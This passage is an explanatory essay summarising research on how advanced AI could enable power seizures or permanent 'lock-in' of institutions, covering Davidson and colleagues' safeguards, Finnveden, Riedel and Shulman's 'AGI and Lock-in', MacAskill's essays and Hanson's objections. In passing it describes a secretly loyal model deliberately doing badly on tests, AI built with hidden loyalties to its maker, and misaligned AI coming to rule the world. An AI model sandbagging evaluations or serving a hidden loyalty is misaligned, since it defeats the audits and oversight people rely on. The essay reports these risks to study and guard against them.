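Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for cyber defenders resemble what the second row describes. The last row may matter most against a president who wants to expand his powers gradually, because an opposition party with an equally good AI adviser could spot the same loopholes and challenge their use in court. A parliament would still need staff able to use the adviser and judges willing to hear the case.

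Sharing also requires people to know which capabilities exist. Davidson and colleagues want companies to disclose what their internal models can do, who uses them and with how much computing power. Secret details would go to legislators from all major parties and to independent experts. Davidson and colleagues also want AI to alert outsiders if someone asks it for help with a coup. But a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests, so disclosure depends on audits. It also depends on somebody having the power to act on what is disclosed. Inspectors warned governments about North Korea's plutonium, but North Korea still built the bomb.

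A single national AI project would weaken most of these checks, because no outside company could match its tools or replace its products. But it might slow a dangerous race and better protect models from theft. Davidson and colleagues oppose such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, in which case they want courts, legislative committees and preferably allied countries to oversee it. They mention the wartime Quebec Agreement, under which the United States, Britain and Canada jointly managed the development of nuclear weapons.

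### If the leader can remove the safeguards

Most of these measures restrain the people who could most easily abolish them. But Davidson and colleagues argued in April 2025 that some would be hard for any one party to remove, since a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. Ten months later, the Pentagon responded to terms it disliked by turning to other suppliers. A limit in a contract is therefore much weaker than a law that binds every supplier, though a law still needs officials who will enforce it.

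Many people who might seize power are probably opportunists, who would act if a safe chance came up but wouldn't spend years creating one. If a company requires its chief executive to get three colleagues' approval before using an unrestricted model, he could perhaps get rid of the rule, but he would have to explain why, and the colleagues would notice. Such a rule can deter an opportunist only if it is already in place when the model becomes capable enough to make seizing power worth the risk, and only while the company still employs those colleagues.

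## Proposals to make good institutions permanent with AGI

The rules that might stop a seizure of power depend on colleagues, judges and legislators, who all eventually leave or die, but AI systems don't have to. If robots and AI officials could keep a dictator in power indefinitely, they might also uphold free elections or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine this possibility in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They use "AGI" to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

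They argue that people with AGI could build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but they don't claim that this is likely. The feasibility claim had lacked a detailed defence until then. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy, conceded that his discussion of such extreme stability relied on some informal notes by Riedel rather than an in-depth technical report.

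### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the long-run future locks in when it was notably uncertain before, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability. The probabilities are those an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations. Human extinction would be a lock-in event. So would settlers leaving for distant stars in many directions, if nobody could ever coordinate them again.

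The philosopher Toby Ord instead calls a feature locked in when it is almost impossible to change. That definition leaves out a ruler who could change the system tomorrow but never will. The newer definition covers this ruler, but the paper that proposes it acknowledges that it doesn't distinguish a society that rashly freezes today's best guess from one that has thought for centuries, is still open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind.

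### Why governments have not lasted

| Source of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign states | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, the Aztec empire about a century | A world government or a similarly broad alliance |
| Ageing and death | New leaders bring new views | Much longer human lives, or AI officials that don't age |
| New technology | Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread | A point at which no major inventions remain, or one side so strong that inventions can't threaten it |
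| Rebellion | Soldiers stage a coup or let one succeed | Loyal AI in place of soldiers and police |

The evidence is mixed on how much ageing contributes to political change. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg, who estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, so a cure for ageing might do little by itself to keep dictators in power.

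Foreign countries can also change a government without invading. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. Citizens of a world government would have no other country to compare it with, so good institutions as well as bad ones would no longer face this pressure.

### Storing an institution's purpose

A written constitution always leaves gaps. For example, nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology, because they didn't record enough of their views. With AGI, an institution's founders could store a mind as well as a text. The mind might be a whole-brain emulation (a working digital copy of a person's brain) or a new AI that had discussed unusual cases with the founders until it could predict their answers. If a hard case arose a thousand years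 later, the institution could start up the stored mind, explain the facts and ask for a ruling.

The stored data would have to survive unchanged. The simplest form of digital error correction keeps several copies of every bit and uses the majority value. If each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping before the next check, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. More efficient codes give similar protection with less storage.

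Long calculations need protection too, because a mistake in one step can spoil every later one. A system can run each step on several machines and pass on the most common result. The hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a trillion steps to a million trillion would take about 50% more hardware per step.

These methods assume that errors are independent, but a meteorite that hits a data centre damages every copy inside. The institution would therefore keep copies all over the world and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues think natural disasters pose little threat to the institution. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their global damage by blocking sunlight with dust, and AI systems that run on nuclear power could survive that.

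### Keeping the AI's goals from drifting

Even if storage is perfect, an AI that governs has to keep learning about the world, and learning could cause value drift, a change in what a person or AI system aims for. Error correction can't prevent this drift, because it comes from processing new information correctly, not from damage. The risk is greater if an AI's goals are mixed up with its habits and knowledge, as human values seem to be.

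The institution would also need AI that shared its goals, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Finnveden and colleagues think solving a simplified version of the alignment problem would be enough. The AI would need only human-level ability. It wouldn't have to compete with unaligned systems if the institution could ban them, so developers could use slow and expensive methods. Its values would only have to be close to the founders'. For example, an AI that enforced a weapons ban could decide some borderline cases differently than the founders would, as long as it stopped every flagrant violation.

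The main check against drift is to consult a fresh copy of the stored mind, which has had no time to drift. The institution would do this for high-stakes decisions, telling the copy only what it needed to know. Because the briefing could sway the answer, several copies would hear the evidence in different orders and then compare their conclusions.

The institution could frequently reset AI systems that do routine work to a state it had tested. Some jobs, such as research, require long experience, so the AI systems doing them would have supervisors that had learned less and could veto dangerous actions. The supervisors could also test these systems in simulated crises and look for disloyalty in their internal computations, if the tools for that become good enough. Finnveden and colleagues warn that such treatment could be seriously wrong if the AI systems have moral status.

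Some information might defeat these checks. Suppose an argument convinces every copy that studies it but appals every copy that hears only a summary. The institution can't easily tell whether the first group has learned something or gone wrong. If it feared drift enough, it could settle for a tolerable compromise and keep its AI away from the argument. In the extreme case, it would halt philosophical and technological progress altogether.

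Majority votes help against random drift. Suppose 11 copies judge a case, each with an independent 10% chance of getting it wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least six of them err, which happens about 0.03% of the time. But over a thousand such decisions, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is still about 26%. With 21 copies, the chance over a thousand decisions falls to about 0.1%.

A vote among the copies doesn't correct a flaw they all share. If the original mind misunderstands 1% of cases, every copy will misunderstand the same 1%, and a thousand copies will agree on the wrong answer. Shared flaws are therefore a bigger concern here than random ones, as they are with robot soldiers that all run one model.

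### Defence by a dominant institution

Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues imagine a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. It can make as many loyal AI systems as it needs, so its workforce would not go on strike. The same would be true of a dictatorship run on obedient AI.

It could also afford to have an AI guard watch each person day and night. At 2022 prices, renting computing power roughly equal to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, so each guard would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At the slower rate, each guard would cost about $2,400 a year after two decades.

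That much surveillance is probably unnecessary. The institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, becoming a military rival or leaving for unsettled parts of space. It would have little reason to censor its critics, because they couldn't overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about computer security, since one successful hack might do worldwide damage when power is so centralised. They make an exception for alien civilisations, which could be equally powerful but are probably billions of years away.

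They add that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let citizens change its policies by voting. But citizens would have no remedy if it stopped honouring the results.

### The conditions, and how confident the authors are

All of this requires AGI and a solution to at least the simplified alignment problem. It also requires a large majority of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world.

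| Claim, assuming AGI | The authors' confidence |
|---|---|
| An institution could preserve detailed values without loss | The argument seems solid |
| A dominant institution could prevent outside disruption | The argument seems solid |
| AI could share the institution's goals and keep them | Somewhat less certain, though they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift |
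| A civilisation on Earth could be stable for millions of years | Especially confident |
| A society could be stable for a trillion years, if aliens don't interfere | More likely than not |

They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. Their confidence about stability over millions of years comes partly from the option of complete stagnation. A civilisation that gives up growth and invention avoids most of the situations that might change its values, but few people would want to preserve a good institution this way.

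### MacAskill's case that this could happen soon

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that events within the lifetimes of people alive today are fairly likely to shape the very long run. He is responding to the view that every effect of human action short of extinction eventually fades. He accepts that history has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably until the ball settles in one slot.

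Institutions could be made permanent through a constitution enforced by AGI. A dominant country or alliance would train an AGI to understand and uphold the constitution, and would build all military and police AI to obey it. The country or alliance would also store copies of the AGI in several places and restart the original to check its successors. MacAskill compares this to replacing the US Supreme Court with the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, who could say directly what they had meant.

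Two rival countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty. Each would need proof that all of the other's military and police AI would uphold it, which would require a far better understanding of how AI models work internally. Such a treaty could be harder to break than one that relies on nuclear inspectors. When Iran refused access, inspectors could only report it. If a government tried to break an AGI-enforced treaty, its own military and police AI would refuse to help.

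People could also keep power by living indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who expected to die could design their successors. A dictator whose subjects were all designed to love him would not need surveillance.

MacAskill worries about designed successors even if there is no dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. Moral progress may work the same way. If so, parents or companies that choose the next generation's values could end it without meaning to. People might also alter their own minds, for example by making their faith in a religion or party unshakeable.

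Meanwhile, fewer events would upset existing arrangements. Inventions would become rarer as fewer remained to be made, and better forecasts would help leaders avoid mistakes. One power might dominate the world, or defence might become so much easier than attack that borders stopped moving. MacAskill thinks defence could gain this advantage in space, where whoever first settled a star system might hold it indefinitely.

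None of this has to be ready at the start. A government that secures its power for 10 years can use that time to secure 20 more, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Even if each stage had a 10% chance of failure, the government would have about a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would last 10,230 years in total. Finnveden and colleagues likewise expect that stability could grow gradually, without any clear moment at which values lock in.

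MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance is the average squared distance of possible outcomes from their mean, so a fall of a third reduces the standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of spread, by only about 18%. On his estimate, most of the uncertainty about the long-run future would therefore remain in 2100. The figure is a personal judgement without a calculation, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes will occur.

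### Can fixed values survive learning and competition?

Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of MacAskill's case in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. He notes that software never dies but "consistently rots", and that firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, yet their values often change a great deal.

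Firms and nations are weak evidence about AI, because new people keep joining them and nobody can bring back their founders. The point about software is harder to answer. An unchanged program can stop working properly when the systems around it change, and a stored mind could have the same problem. Suppose its founders told it to guarantee one vote for each person, and centuries later it has to decide whether a digital person who makes a million copies of themselves gets a million votes. The original mind may be intact and still have no answer. Any answer it reaches after learning about the new world could count as either faithful interpretation or drift.

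Hanson also argues that long lifespans need not let anyone take over, because it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. Karnofsky likewise names competition between societies as a force that could prevent lock-in. One commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's LessWrong summary of his essay, predicts that those who lock themselves in will lose to those who can still change.

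This argument is persuasive for a country with equally strong rivals. If its fixed rules hold its growth to 2% a year while a rival grows at 3%, the rival will be about 2.6 times as large after a century and about 130 times as large after five. The argument is less persuasive once one institution dominates, because that institution can stop rivals from growing. Fixed goals also don't require fixed methods, so an AI whose goal is to protect elections can adopt any new weapon or technology that helps it do so.

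In another comment on the post, a reader doubts that distant colonies could communicate often enough to avoid changing in different directions. Finnveden and colleagues reply that each colony could carry the same stored values and an agreed procedure for settling differences when colonies meet. That works only if each colony can control drift on its own.

Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes a broader claim in MacAskill's book that history tends to move from early flexibility to later rigidity. His 2025 essay depends less on that pattern, but more on forecasts of what technology not yet built would allow.

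### Agreement, and the danger of preserving bad rule

Finnveden and colleagues regard agreement among rival powers as a much larger obstacle than cost. They suggest that AGI might help, because rivals could jointly design a system to enforce a compromise and wouldn't have to trust each other's future leaders. The rivals would still have to trust the system, though, because if its builder had given it a hidden loyalty, as in the coup scenarios, every other party would have handed its army to that builder. No careful government could sign until auditors could reliably detect such loyalties.

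If countries never reach an agreement, one with a large enough lead could still meet the technical conditions by imposing its own arrangement on the others.

The same stored minds, resets and guards could preserve a bill of rights or a police state. MacAskill thinks people who seek absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, so a lock-in by force would probably be worse than one by an average person. Even well-meaning founders could preserve a mistake. MacAskill warned in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, that locking in today's best guesses could entrench errors that nobody can see yet.

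If people refuse all such tools, someone less scrupulous could use them instead. In his book, MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", meaning that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Several proposals therefore try to lock in as little as possible.

### Stable except for change that people endorse

Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, an AGI might guarantee that elections take place on time, that officials count the votes honestly and that losers leave office. Robots would not obey a general who wanted to cancel an election, but voters could still change taxes, laws, the economic system and most of the constitution.

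Deciding which changes count as endorsed is difficult. A ruling party could follow every election rule and still win forever if it were allowed to create enough voters. MacAskill expects digital beings, who can multiply much faster than humans, would soon hold almost all the votes if they had full political rights (Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, 2025). Denying them any vote might be a grave injustice if they turn out to have moral status. The constitution would therefore need rules on who may create voters and who may design their preferences, and those rules would be hard to get right the first time.

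The founders would also have to decide whether a majority may abolish elections. Allowing it means one bad vote can end democracy permanently, while forbidding it overrules every later generation on at least one question. Forbidding it seems better, since voters who keep their elections can still correct their other mistakes. The AGI's role would also need to be narrow, because if it could cancel any election in which it thought propaganda had misled the voters, it would be choosing the government itself.

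### Commitments that expire

In the same essay, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should end after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people authorise them again. Supporters would then have to win again to keep a law, instead of opponents having to gather enough support to repeal it. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years, arguing that "the earth belongs always to the living generation".

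Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill thinks expiry dates suit questions that nobody yet knows how to answer well, including which rights to give AI systems, how to divide resources in space and how to govern an international AGI project.

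The length of a law or treaty's term matters more if AI speeds up events. If society changed ten times as fast as it does now, a 20-year treaty would cover as much change as a 200-year treaty would today. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems had done a certain amount of computation.

An expiry date protects people only if they are still free to refuse renewal. Twenty years might be long enough for a government to reach lock-in escape velocity, and Martin's alliance of democracies never took down its temporary surveillance system. An AGI-enforced treaty could reduce this danger by having the AGI enforce the expiry date too, so that the military AI stopped following the joint institution's orders on that day. The parties would have to agree in advance on who would command it next.

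Some good agreements are possible only if they are permanent and made early enough. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Moorhouse observes that certain mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty about the future. For example, two countries that each see an even chance of winning the race to AGI might both prefer a guaranteed half of the benefits to a gamble for all of them. Once one country has won, it has no selfish reason to share. A treaty that lapsed after 20 years would let the winner wait and then keep everything. Expiry dates therefore suit rules that may be mistaken, but not agreements meant to bind whoever becomes strongest.

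### Time to reflect before deciding

MacAskill and Ord have also proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what kind of society would be best before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill's book suggests that this could be worth spending many centuries on. He now prefers an idea he calls "viatopia", of which the long reflection is one possible version (Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*). He contrasts it with utopianism, which means choosing an ideal society in advance and aiming straight for it.

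During such a period, people would have to be able to argue freely, and no group could be allowed to use the delay to take over. MacAskill would postpone large-scale settlement of space and try to slow any "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. He suggests compulsory safety tests for AI used in AI development, and international limits on how many chips or power stations countries build each year.

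A government that slowed down alone could fall behind. But MacAskill thinks most leaders would prefer a slower pace, because an economy that doubled every six months, growing about a million-fold in ten years, could destabilise their own rule. He also expects each side's spies to notice if the other speeds up, so both could keep to the limits year by year and respond to cheating. Such monitoring is more plausible for power stations, which satellites can see, than for improvements in software.

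Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much. He worries more about the authority that would protect the debate. Any authority strong enough to hold back competing nations for centuries could also impose its own values, and he thinks values would stop changing much sooner under it than under competition. MacAskill acknowledges a similar risk in plans for a single AGI project and prefers versions that divide power among several companies or democracies.

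Much of Hanson's objection depends on how much the authority has to control. Several countries could jointly forbid a few irreversible acts, such as claiming other star systems or building an army loyal to one person, and leave everything else to ordinary politics. A body enforcing those bans would need far less power than one supervising humanity's moral debate, though still enough to stop its strongest member.
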